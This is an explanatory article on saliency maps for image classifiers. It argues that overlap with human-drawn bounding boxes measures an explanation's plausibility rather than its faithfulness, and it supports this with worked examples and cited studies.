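# Confusing object localisation accuracy with explanation faithfulness

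## What localisation accuracy and faithfulness each measure

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "duck" or "goldfish", along with a score for every label it can assign. The classifiers discussed here are mostly convolutional neural networks, which compute those scores through many layers of learned filters. People can't tell why a network chose a label just by looking at its filters, so researchers make a *score map*, a grid of numbers meant to show how much each position in the image supports a label. A score map drawn in colour over the picture is called a heatmap.

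People judge these maps by both localisation accuracy and faithfulness. Localisation accuracy measures how closely the map's bright area matches the box that a person drew around the object. Faithfulness measures whether the classifier's output depended on the positions that the map marks. Localisation accuracy is easy to compute because large image collections come with human-drawn boxes, and researchers have often used it as a substitute for faithfulness. Whether that substitution is valid matters to anyone who wants to know if a classifier recognises cows or merely the grass under them.

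### From feature maps to a score map

One of the simplest score maps is the class activation map (CAM), which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) builds from the last few steps of a classifier. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called feature maps, typically 14 × 14 cells each in the paper's networks. The value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, written $f_k(x,y)$, is high where some visual pattern occurs, perhaps a beak or rippled water.

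The network then discards position. *Global average pooling* reduces each feature map to a single number $F_k$, its average over all positions. Zhou and colleagues write this as a plain sum, which differs only by a constant factor:

$$F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

Each class $c$ has a learned weight $w_k^c$ for each feature map, and the class score is the weighted total:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

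(A last function, the softmax, turns the scores of all classes into probabilities.) Both sums are finite, so their order does not matter, and swapping them gives the class activation map $M_c$:

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The map thus divides the class score exactly among positions. In an invented picture of four cells, a duck fills the top row, with its beak in the left cell and plain plumage in the right, and water fills the bottom row. One feature map has the value 4 at the beak and 0 elsewhere; another has the value 2 at each water cell and 0 elsewhere. If the weights for "duck" are 1 and 0.5, the class score is 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. The map's values are 4 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row, which also add up to 6, so a third of the score came from water.

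The equality holds for cells of the last feature grid but not for pixels. Each cell's value depends on a region of the image much wider than the cell itself, but stretching a 14 × 14 grid over the image assumes that the value came from the pixels directly beneath the cell. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim more than the algebra shows when they describe a CAM as showing the "discriminative image regions used by the CNN".

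CAM works only for networks that end in pooling and one layer of weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that restriction by changing where the weights come from. Their method computes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ (how much the score would move if one cell of a feature map $A^k$ moved slightly) and averages it over all $Z$ positions:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

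ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only positions that raise the score remain. In the kind of network that CAM requires, the gradient is the same at every position and proportional to $w_k^c$, so Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values. Grad-CAM also works on other networks, but there the weights are a linear approximation to the layers that follow, and the map doesn't have to add up to the class score.

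### From score map to box

Zhou and colleagues wanted to find objects as well as to explain classifiers. Weakly supervised object localisation is the task of finding an object's position with a model that learned only from image-level labels. A score map has no edges, though, and the standard test needs a box, which takes several steps of processing:

1. Normalise the map, since raw values vary greatly from image to image. One way is to divide by the maximum; another, min-max normalisation, first subtracts the minimum, so that values run from 0 to 1.
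2. Keep the cells above an *extraction threshold*. Zhou and colleagues used 20% of the map's maximum, Selvaraju and colleagues 15%.
3. Find the largest connected region among the cells that remain.
4. Draw the tightest upright box around that region.
5. Compare it with the human box $B$ by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

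$$\mathrm{IoU}(P,B) = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|}$$

Localisation accuracy is the share of images on which the predicted box $P$ has an IoU of at least 0.5, the usual threshold.

The threshold has a large effect. Suppose the human-drawn box covers 4 × 4 = 16 cells, and the map is brightest in part of the object and fades past its edges.

| Extraction threshold | Predicted box | Shared cells | Cells covered together | IoU | Result at 0.5 |
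|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 × 6, contains the object | 16 | 36 | 0.44 | fails |
| Higher | 5 × 5, contains the object | 16 | 25 | 0.64 | passes |
| Very high | 2 × 3, inside the object | 6 | 16 | 0.38 | fails |

All three rows come from one map of one classifier's output on one image, so the explanation did not change between the failure and the pass. Partly because published methods have chosen their thresholds in different ways, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, proposed reporting each method at its own best threshold. Their revised score also accepts the best-matching region instead of the largest one, and averages over IoU requirements of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

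For some published figures, the classifier must also name the object correctly. The best network of Zhou and colleagues had a top-1 localisation error of 56.4% on the validation images of ImageNet, the standard collection for this work. It mislabelled 35.0% of them, and every mislabelled image counts as a localisation failure whatever its map looks like. The remaining errors, about 21 percentage points, are images with the right label but a bad box. Choe and colleagues prefer to score the map for the true class regardless of the prediction, a convention called "GT-known" (GT for ground truth). A localisation figure is hard to interpret without knowing which convention produced it.

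### Measures that skip the box

Two other measures compare a map with a human annotation and need no extraction threshold. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) defined one of them, the *pointing game*, in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The experimenter supplies the name of an object in the image, computes the map for that class and finds its highest point. The point is a hit if it lies on an annotated instance of the object, or within 15 pixels of one in their tests, and otherwise a miss. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over object categories.

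Always pointing at the centre of the picture, without a map or a classifier, scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, while CAM scored 80.8%. On COCO, whose scenes are more crowded, pointing at the centre scored 27.7%. Part of any pointing score therefore reflects where photographers tend to put objects.

Localisation accuracy is itself more than one property, and pointing and box-drawing tests can also rank maps in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their own method, which passes a class score down through a network's positive connections. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class", which leaves mostly the most distinctive part of the object. It scored 85.1% on the pointing game on VOC 2007, against 79.3% for the plain version, but its box error on ImageNet was higher, at 57.0% against 38.7%. An accurate box depends on the map showing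 the full extent of the object, while pointing depends on only one well-placed cell.

The *energy-based pointing game* comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, which introduced a CAM variant that weights each feature map by the class score the network gives when that feature map masks the image. The measure is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the human box:

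$$\text{Proportion} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{box}} L^c_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{box}} L^c_{ij} + \sum_{(i,j)\notin \text{box}} L^c_{ij}}$$

In the duck picture, the human box is the top row, so the proportion is 4/6, or 0.67, and the pointing game records a hit. A flat map would score the box's share of the image, so large objects inflate the result. The *Score-CAM* experiment therefore left out images whose object filled more than half the frame. On 500 of the remaining images, Score-CAM placed 63.7% of its value inside the box, and Grad-CAM placed 48.1%. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, reports that recent studies often use this proportion to compare algorithms.

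### Faithfulness and plausibility

The vocabulary for discussing faithfulness comes largely from research on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use *plausible* for how far an explanation convinces people, and *faithful* for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A score map is faithful to the degree that it shows what the model's output depended on. Its plausibility is how well it agrees with what a person expects, such as a box around the duck.

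An explanation can have either property without the other, and an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

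Two of their guidelines apply to bounding boxes. The first is that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. The second is that these tests should not use human-provided correct answers, such as bounding boxes, because such answers bring in an idea of what the model *ought* to do. By this standard, every localisation measure described above is a measure of plausibility.

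Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, not as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always expose a mismatch. It is therefore more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both their distinction and their graded view.

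### Perturbation tests

Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define, because image datasets don't record what a classifier depended on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a map assigns an unknown importance to every input feature, while the model produces only one prediction to constrain them all. Researchers commonly address this by changing the image and observing how the model's output changes.

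*Occlusion* is the simplest test of faithfulness. Researchers cover one patch of the image at a time, rerun the classifier and record how far the class score falls, then map the falls across all the patches. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as a reference for faithfulness, in a separate section from their localisation results. On 2,510 PASCAL images, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps (1 for identical ordering, 0 for no relation) was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful than CAM, which may be true, but both correlations are low.

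*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) turned the idea into two scores that have since become standard. *Deletion* removes pixels in the map's ranked order, most important first, and plots the predicted class's probability against the fraction removed. If the top-ranked pixels are the ones the output depended on, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. *Insertion* starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same pair of ideas for text as comprehensiveness (how much the output changes without the top-ranked features) and sufficiency (how much of the output those features produce alone).

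The way pixels are removed affects the scores. A classifier may mistake an oval patch of photograph on a plain grey canvas for a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges to mislead the network. For deletion they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharply concentrated maps do better on deletion, which starts from the original image, and spread-out maps do better on insertion, which starts far from it. Any removal also adds something artificial to the image, so the score may fall for reasons other than the missing evidence.

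The duck picture shows how a perturbation test and a localisation measure can disagree. The example assumes that deleting a cell removes its contribution and leaves the others unchanged, which simplifies how a real network behaves. The class activation map (4 and 0 above, 1 and 1 below) ranks the beak first, then the two water cells, then the plumage. Deleting the cells in that order takes the class score from 6 to 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the area under the curve is 1.5. A second map, with 4 and 2 above and 0 and 0 below, covers the duck and gives the water no weight, so its energy proportion is 1.0, against 0.67 for the class activation map. Its deletion order is beak, plumage, water, water, which takes the score from 6 to 2, 2, 1 and 0. The area is 2.0, which is worse. The second map agrees better with the human box because it leaves out the water, which the classifier used.

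### Two inferences from one score

People draw two conclusions from a good localisation score, and they need separate treatment.

One mistake is to infer that a map faithfully reports what the classifier depended on because it overlaps the object well. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) states the premise behind this inference, calling it "reasonable to expect that a dependable explanation map overlaps with a target object". Petsiuk and colleagues had already objected to this. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road, a map that marks the road is correct, but scoring it against a box around the car counts the road as an error. The formula for IoU compares a predicted box with a human box and has no term for the classifier. The classifier affects the score only through the map, so IoU can't establish whether the map reflects what the classifier used.

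The other conclusion is that, because the map falls on the object, the model reasons from the object and not from the *context*, meaning everything in the image outside the labelled object. This is what a person auditing a classifier usually wants to know. Drawing this conclusion from a heatmap requires the conclusion about the map as a premise, but that premise is not enough. In the duck picture, the class activation map is faithful by construction and its highest point is on the duck, yet a third of the classifier's score comes from water.

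It can be true that a model relies on the object and false that its map is faithful, or the reverse. A classifier may rely wholly on the duck while its map covers the duck for an unrelated reason, such as a tendency to highlight the middle of every photograph. The belief about the model is then correct, but the map is no evidence for it. The two conclusions therefore need different experiments. To test the map, researchers can perturb parts of the image in the order the map ranks them, or build the training data so that they know in advance what the model must use. To test the model, they can remove the object or the background and read the output, without a heatmap.

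A model that uses the object may still rely on features of it that are irrelevant to the label. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The classifier labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. Adding male nurses and female doctors to the training images raised accuracy on a more balanced test set from 82% to 90%. The pointing game would have scored the original classifier's maps as hits, because a face lies inside any box drawn around a person.

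## How published work has used box overlap to judge explanations

Class activation maps have been used from the start both to find objects and to explain classifiers. Localisation error is the right measure of how well they find objects. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM separately for each purpose. Some later papers keep that separation, while others judge the explanation by its box-overlap score.

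### A centred rectangle as a competitor

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, worried that if polar bears are the only class photographed in snow, a classifier can label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow. They suggested that a score map could test "what the classifier is really looking at". Their method trains a second network, without human-drawn boxes, to produce a mask for a given image and class. The mask has to be small and smooth, and the classifier must recognise the class from the part that the mask keeps but not from the rest.

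They called object localisation "a possible metric" for evaluation. They gave the masking network the true label, kept the part of the mask above 0.5, drew the tightest box around all of it, and counted a success if the box's IoU with any human-drawn box exceeded 0.5. On ImageNet's validation images, masks that explained ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, had an error of 36.7%. This was a strong result for finding objects, since a system trained on human-drawn boxes had an error of 34.3%.

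They also scored two boxes that need no map, one covering the whole image and a centred one covering half of it. The table compares these boxes with maps of another classifier, GoogLeNet. The last column gives a second measure, the crop score, which is explained below.

| Source of the box | Localisation error (%) | Crop score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7 | 1.366 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 57.8 | not reported |
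| CAM | 48.1 | not reported |
| Centred rectangle | 46.3 | 0.645 |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.0 | not reported |
| Plain gradient | 41.7 | 0.451 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 39.0 | 0.415 |
| Masking network | 36.9 | 0.318 |
| Human boxes | 0.0 | 0.284 |

The centred rectangle beat both CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. The rectangle is the same for every image and does not depend on GoogLeNet. Dabkowski and Gal attributed its success to the large central objects in many ImageNet pictures. Later localisation benchmarks have used similar baselines.

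Dabkowski and Gal's masking network beat the rectangle by more than nine percentage points, but that margin need not come from the classifier. In early training runs, when the masking network always received the true label, it learned to ignore the label and mask whatever object dominated the picture. Dabkowski and Gal discovered this during training and fixed it by supplying a false label 30% of the time and penalising any mask drawn for that label. A box test on pictures with one dominant object probably would not have revealed the fault, because a mask over the dominant object scores well on that test.

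The crop score does consult the classifier. It cuts out the box, shows the classifier only that crop, and combines the crop's share of the image, $a$, with the probability $p$ that the classifier then gives the class:

$$s(a,p) = \log(\max(a,\,0.05)) - \log(p)$$

A crop of a quarter of the image that keeps a probability of 0.9 scores −1.28, while the whole image at the same probability scores 0.11. The masking network came close to the human boxes, and Dabkowski and Gal took this as evidence that its boxes are about as interpretable as human ones. GoogLeNet can recognise many objects from a tight crop, but the crop score doesn't measure what the network relies on when the rest of the scene is present.

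Dabkowski and Gal also attributed a box error to the classifier being explained. Masks for AlexNet, an older network, had an error of 39.8%, which they thought was "probably" because AlexNet needs more of the surrounding image to make a prediction. If so, the larger masks were correct, but the box test counted their extra area as error. They also noticed that masks for "ski" and "bearskin" in individual pictures covered more than the object, apparently because the classifier needed supporting evidence.

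### Score-CAM's two evaluations

Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM's faithfulness and localisation separately. For faithfulness, they used each map to blank half the pixels in its image and measured the change in the class score on 2,000 ImageNet images. The score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM's maps and 47.8% with Grad-CAM's. It rose on 30.6% of images with Score-CAM and 19.6% with Grad-CAM. Score-CAM also did better on the insertion and deletion tests. They concluded that Score-CAM finds the region that matters to the network "rather than just finding what human think is important".

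"Score-CAM: Score-Weighted Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks" introduced the energy-based pointing game, a localisation test, to measure "the quality of the generated saliency map through localization ability". That description is too broad, because the test measures only the proportion of the map's energy that falls inside a bounding box.

Besides leaving out large objects, Wang and colleagues kept only images with a single box for the target class, so Score-CAM's 63.7% applies only to single objects of small or moderate size. If a classifier relies more on context when the object is small, a box is least reliable as a guide to the classifier's evidence on these same images.

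Score-CAM came first on both kinds of test, but the other methods ranked differently, so the box result alone would not have identified the second-best method for faithfulness. A method that searches for the best mask for each image separately placed 56.1% of its value inside the box, second only to Score-CAM, yet had the worst average drop of the five methods compared, at 63.5%. RISE had the lowest proportion inside the box, 36.3%, but its average drop of 47.0% was slightly better than Grad-CAM's. The two tests used different random samples of images, so small differences mean little.

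Wang and colleagues also observed that Score-CAM could localise well even when the classifier was bad, which weakens the case for using localisation as a measure of quality. They illustrated this with a network with 22.0% accuracy, whose map became cleaner and more focused after further training raised accuracy to 90.1%. They complained that much earlier work had treated visual explanation as a way to localise objects and had neglected its use for analysing the model. In their example of such analysis, a network labelled a picture of a bicycle as "person". They compared the maps for the two classes and blamed the training set, in which most pictures of bicycles also contained people.

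### The assumption that good models use the object

Using box overlap to judge an explanation requires an assumption about which features the model uses. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) state this assumption explicitly in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*. They note that nobody has a list of the features a trained network relies on, and call it a "natural assumption" that a well-trained model would "make predictions based on the features from the object itself". Under that assumption, they write, the evaluation can be relaxed to checking whether the map locates the object.

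The assumption does give localisation tests some force. If the classifier uses only the object, a map whose highest values lie on the background is wrong. It doesn't follow that a map on the object is right, as the centred rectangle shows. And Li and colleagues note that even under their assumption a good map need not cover the whole object, since the classifier may depend on a small part of it. They therefore avoided ordinary IoU and used the pointing game along with a ratio of their own, the share of the map's bright area $S$ that lies on the annotated object $M$:

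$$\mathrm{IoSR} = \frac{|M \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Here $S$ contains the positions whose score is above half the map's maximum. A small bright spot on a duck's beak would give a value of 1 for this ratio and close to 0 for IoU.

Li and colleagues concede that a localisation score may be poor either because the map misrepresents the model or because the model is not using the object. They are less careful about good scores, which they take to show that the model recognises the object and that the map locates the discriminative part, although a good score alone establishes neither.

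Their own case study found images on which the assumption seems to fail. They searched for "Clever Hans" predictions, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's gestures, by selecting images that combined high confidence in the class, a low localisation score and a high insertion score. In these images, a ResNet-50 network seemed to recognise people by the horse or motorbike beside them. On COCO, the label "tennis racket" seemed to be based on the court, and "baseball glove" on the player's outfit. The network made the same kind of error on test images that contained a motorbike and no rider, which it labelled "person".

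This is a better use of boxes than the one the assumption supports. The insertion score indicates whether to trust the map, and the box then shows whether the evidence on the map lies on the object. If the map scores well on insertion, a low localisation score is a finding about the classifier rather than a mark against the map. However, the search depends on how reliable the insertion score is, and it can't find cases in which a poor map hides the classifier's use of context. Researchers can also test the assumption directly by deliberately building classifiers that violate it.

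### What "faithfulness" refers to in recent papers

Two papers from 2026 use the word "faithfulness" for agreement with human annotations. Both concern *concept bottleneck models*, which first score concepts that people can name, such as "curved beak", and then predict the label from those scores. These models are meant to let a person inspect and correct the concepts.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, propose a model of this kind that produces a map for each concept and each class. They define its "locality faithfulness" through the model's output. If $S_{c^i}$ is the map for concept $i$, then masking the image $\mathbf{x}$ with it should leave concept $i$ with the highest score:

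$$\arg\max_j f(\mathbf{x} \odot S_{c^i})_j = i$$

This is a perturbation test that uses no human mask. But where human masks exist, Zhang and colleagues measure locality faithfulness by IoU, by the closely related Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas), and by "Compact IoU", which is the same ratio as IoSR. When there are no annotations, they use average drop and similar measures, which they describe as surrogates. By their own definition, the overlap measures should be the surrogates, since average drop and similar measures are computed by masking the image and reading the model's output, while IoU doesn't involve the output.

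The choice of metric affects which model scores better. Zhang and colleagues report that, on ImageNet pictures with masks for visual attributes, SL-CBM surpasses the other models in locality faithfulness wherever annotations exist. For concept maps, this holds on Compact IoU, where SL-CBM scores 44.57% and a rival model called CSS scores 39.32%, but CSS is slightly ahead on plain IoU, at 17.13% against 16.21%. SL-CBM has the smaller average drop, at 3.65% against 7.30%. The researchers also weight the scores by classification accuracy, so a model can raise its "faithfulness" score by classifying more images correctly, even if its maps don't change.

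In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) use "spatial faithfulness" to mean the share of concept maps whose peak is no further from the right bird part than 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird. The measure relies on keypoints, which are the positions of parts such as the beak and tail that annotators marked in CUB's bird photographs.

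In Saralajew and colleagues' work, unlike the earlier cases, there is little doubt about what the map shows. Their model scores each position using only a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, and a concept's score is the best match at any position, so the peak identifies exactly which patch produced the score. When the training labels were identical for every bird of a species, the peak was close to the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Saralajew and colleagues concluded that the model was using the head, which distinguishes species well, to predict concepts about the body, wing and tail. With labels made separately for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

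They then checked this by occlusion. Blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by 0.755 for head concepts and by 0.135 for concepts belonging to other parts, on a scale from −1 to 1. So the low keypoint score for body concepts arose because the model relied on the wrong place in the image, and the map showed this accurately. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the map was faithful but implausible. Saralajew and colleagues measured whether the model's evidence matches the name of the concept, which they elsewhere call, more clearly, grounding.

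Other recent papers report the two properties under separate names. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, explain object detectors, which output boxes as well as labels. They list insertion and deletion as "Faithfulness Metrics" and pointing scores as "Location Metrics". On COCO, two settings of their method and one setting of the slower search it approximates all had a pointing score of 0.9894, but their insertion scores ranged from 0.4785 to 0.5459. Nearly every map had its peak in the right place, so the pointing score could not distinguish methods that differed in faithfulness.

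A paper can report localisation and faithfulness in separate columns and still use the localisation score to make a claim about the model in its discussion. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, study vision transformers, which split an image into patches and pass information between them through attention weights. They trained one copy of a network to classify birds and another to write captions for them, then fine-tuned both as classifiers. They made maps from the attention weights and assessed localisation by measuring how much of each map fell outside the bird's outline. To assess faithfulness, they used a perturbation test following Chefer and colleagues (2021), masking patches from most to least salient, then in the reverse order in a second run.

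With maps made from attention weights alone, the caption-trained network placed 56.4% of its map on the background, compared with 61.2% for the other network. Kibria and Lafond describe a lower figure as "reduced reliance on background context", but neither of their tests removes the background and checks the output. The perturbation results only partly support their reading. The caption-trained network lost confidence faster when the most salient patches were removed first, as it should if its maps are faithful. It also lost more confidence when the least salient patches were removed first. Those patches aren't all background, but if a network ranks the background lower and still loses more confidence when low-ranked patches are removed, it may not rely on the background any less.

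### The case for using boxes

The most obvious advantage of boxes over perturbation tests is that they require less computation. Once annotations exist, scoring a map takes simple arithmetic and no further runs of the classifier. Wang and colleagues added or removed 1% of the pixels at a time for their insertion and deletion curves, which means about a hundred runs for each curve on each image. The advantage disappears when a dataset has no boxes, which Li and colleagues say is common in classification.

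A box test also does not alter the image, so it avoids the artefacts that removing pixels can introduce. In one example from Dabkowski and Gal, a mask whose changes are almost invisible stops a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. In an insertion sequence for an aeroplane from Li and colleagues, the probability jumps from near zero to nearly one after a few more pixels appear. Researchers who distrust such results have good reason to want a measure that uses only unaltered images.

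The strongest argument for box overlap is that annotators drew the boxes without seeing any map, whereas some explanation methods closely resemble the tests that score them. Score-CAM computes its weights by masking the image, and average drop scores the finished map by the same operation. Dabkowski and Gal's masking network trains on an objective similar to their crop score. Success on such a test may partly reflect the resemblance. Methods can also be designed to exploit a perturbation measure. Zhang and colleagues distrust average drop because it fails to expose Fake-CAM, an adversarial method designed to score well. But the boxes are also independent of the classifier, so overlap with them is weak evidence of what the classifier used.

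Boxes can also expose a map that ignores the class. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog that don't overlap, and a method draws the same map for both labels, the map's peak can lie on at most one of the animals, so scoring each class against its own box will record at least one miss. This works only when the image contains several labelled objects. Kibria and Lafond use attention maps that are the same for every class, and justify this by noting that each bird photograph has a single labelled object.

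In practice the check can be weak even on crowded images. Li and colleagues compared each method's maps for the most and least likely class of an image, which requires no boxes. For guided backpropagation, which mostly traces edges, the correlation between the two maps was 0.99, so the class made almost no difference. Its average pointing score on PASCAL VOC and COCO was still 0.551, higher than the 0.512 for occlusion maps, whose correlation between classes was −0.099. In Dabkowski and Gal's comparison on ImageNet boxes, guided backpropagation also had a lower error than CAM, 42.0% against 48.1%.

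## Why overlap with an object does not imply a faithful explanation

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also classifies localisation measures as measures of plausibility. A map's plausibility does not establish what the classifier used or whether the map shows it, so there are four possible cases. In the table, a high score means that most of the map's value lies inside the human-drawn box.

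| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses only the object | High score | High or low score |
| Classifier uses only the context | Low score | High or low score |

An unfaithful map can fall anywhere, including on the object, so a high score rules out only one of the four cases, a faithful map of a classifier that uses context alone. A classifier could recognise ducks by the water while the map marks the duck anyway. The score would then be high, but both conclusions that people draw from it would be false. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), another review, cites an argument that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" evaluates the model and not the explanation. But a reasonable-looking map is weak evidence about the model too, unless we have some other reason to trust the map.

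A classifier can also use both object and context, and a high localisation score then rules out even less. For example, a map of 100 cells might contain an object that fills a rectangle of 10 cells, each with a value of 0.8, while each of the other 90 cells has a value of 0.1. If the map is faithful, the object contributes 8 to the class score and the context contributes 9. An extraction threshold at 20% of the maximum, or 0.16, removes every context cell and leaves a box that fits the object exactly. The IoU is 1, although more than half of the class score came from context. The energy-based pointing game would give this map only 47%, the share of its total value that lies inside the box.

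### When the background predicts the class better than part of the object

Choe and colleagues proved a result about localisation that also shows how a faithful map can fail a localisation test. They treat an image as made up of small overlapping patches, each showing one *cue*, such as a duck's head, its feet, water or sky. Global average pooling averages the scores of all the patches, so a network that learns to predict the image's label also learns a score for each patch. Choe and colleagues interpret a class activation map as an approximation to $p(Y=1 \mid M)$, the probability that an image belongs to the class ($Y=1$) given that a patch shows cue $M$.

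Their lemma assumes the best case, in which each patch's score is exactly this probability. Some threshold then separates all object patches from all background patches if and only if

$$\frac{p(Y=1 \mid M^{\mathrm{fg}})}{p(Y=1 \mid M^{\mathrm{bg}})} \geq 1$$

for every object cue $M^{\mathrm{fg}}$ and every background cue $M^{\mathrm{bg}}$. If the condition holds, the threshold can go between the lowest object score and the highest background score. If it fails for one pair of cues, any threshold low enough to keep the object cue also keeps the background cue. (The lemma assumes a continuous distribution of scores, so that exact ties have probability zero. With a short list of cues, a tie would also make separation impossible.)

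The numbers in the next example are invented. A dataset contains equal numbers of duck pictures and other pictures, all of the same size, so Bayes' rule reduces to

$$p(\text{duck} \mid \text{cue}) = \frac{p(\text{cue} \mid \text{duck})}{p(\text{cue} \mid \text{duck}) + p(\text{cue} \mid \text{other})}$$

| Cue | Share of patches in duck pictures | Share of patches in other pictures | Probability of "duck" given the cue |
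|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5% | 0.1% | 0.98 |
| Water | 40% | 5% | 0.89 |
| Feet | 1% | 0.5% | 0.67 |

Some of the other pictures show similar birds, so heads and feet also occur there. A threshold of 0.95 keeps only the head, 0.8 keeps the head and the water, and 0.6 keeps the head, the water and the feet. No threshold keeps the head and feet without the water.

To fix this, Choe and colleagues suggest collecting more duck pictures with visible feet or more pictures of water without ducks. If water fills 40% of the patches in the other pictures too, the probability of "duck" given water falls to 0.5, and a threshold of 0.6 now keeps the head and feet and removes the water. The duck photographs in their example contain far more lake than feet, but that abundance alone does not cause the problem. In the corrected dataset, water is still 40 times as common as feet in duck pictures, but it no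 longer distinguishes duck pictures from the others.

Suppose a classifier has learned the probabilities in the table and uses them to score each patch. A faithful map must give water a higher value than feet, so it will make localisation errors at every threshold. A map that separated the whole duck from the water would have to rank feet above water, which would misrepresent how the classifier scores them. Adding pictures of water without ducks to the training data improves localisation by changing what the classifier learns, so the map can then be both faithful and accurate.

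Choe and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about explanations. They claim that image-level labels alone cannot, in general, determine where an object is, so researchers need some box labels. They supply these when they re-run the benchmarks. They also test several explanation methods, but as possible ways to find objects, and they note that explanation research has its own tests.

The lemma also has limits as an argument about explanations. It concerns exact recovery of the object, whereas the usual test accepts an IoU of 0.5, so a box that misses a duck's feet may pass easily. It assumes that each patch contributes separately, although a real network can combine cues. Most importantly, its probabilities describe the photographs and not any particular classifier, and a network trained on those photographs might learn to recognise heads and ignore water. The lemma shows that a faithful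 map can localise badly even for an ideal learner, but not how often this happens.

### Distinctive parts and whole objects

As Li and colleagues noted, a classifier that uses only the object may need only a small part of it. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes explaining a classifier, which means finding the small cues that distinguish a class, from localisation, which means finding the object's full extent. If a classifier recognises a bird by its head, and the head fills a tenth of the human-drawn box, a map that marks exactly the head has an IoU of 0.1 and fails the localisation test. Lowering the extraction threshold, or changing the method to spread the map, may produce a passing box, but only by including parts that the classifier did not use. Choe and colleagues describe most localisation methods since CAM as attempts to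 make maps cover more of the object.

Kim and colleagues built a classifier, CALM, that treats the position $z$ of the decisive cue as a hidden variable. The probability of class $y$ for image $x$ is a sum over positions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y, z \mid x)$$

The map's value at $z$ is $p(y, z \mid x)$, so the values add up exactly to the predicted probability. CALM also outperformed CAM at localisation, but only after Kim and colleagues added steps that aggregate the model's outputs, such as summing the maps for several classes. The map that explains a prediction therefore differed from the map that gave the best box, even though both came from the same model.

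To test CALM as an explanation, Kim and colleagues used pairs of bird species that differ only in certain annotated attributes, such as those of the head and wing. They subtracted one species' map from the other's and checked whether the difference fell on the parts that differ. This is a better test than overlap with a box around the whole bird, because it uses only the parts that should matter for the choice. However, it still relies on annotators for the right answer, so a classifier that told the species apart by habitat would fail even if its map were faithful.

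### How much of the image each cell depends on

A heatmap can peak on a duck because of the water around it. Each cell in a network's last feature grid has a *receptive field*, the region of the image that can affect its value. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) gives the example of a network with an input of 224 × 224 pixels, a receptive field of 200 × 200 and a final grid of 4 × 4 cells. Each cell can depend on about 80% of the image, but in a heatmap it covers only about a sixteenth.

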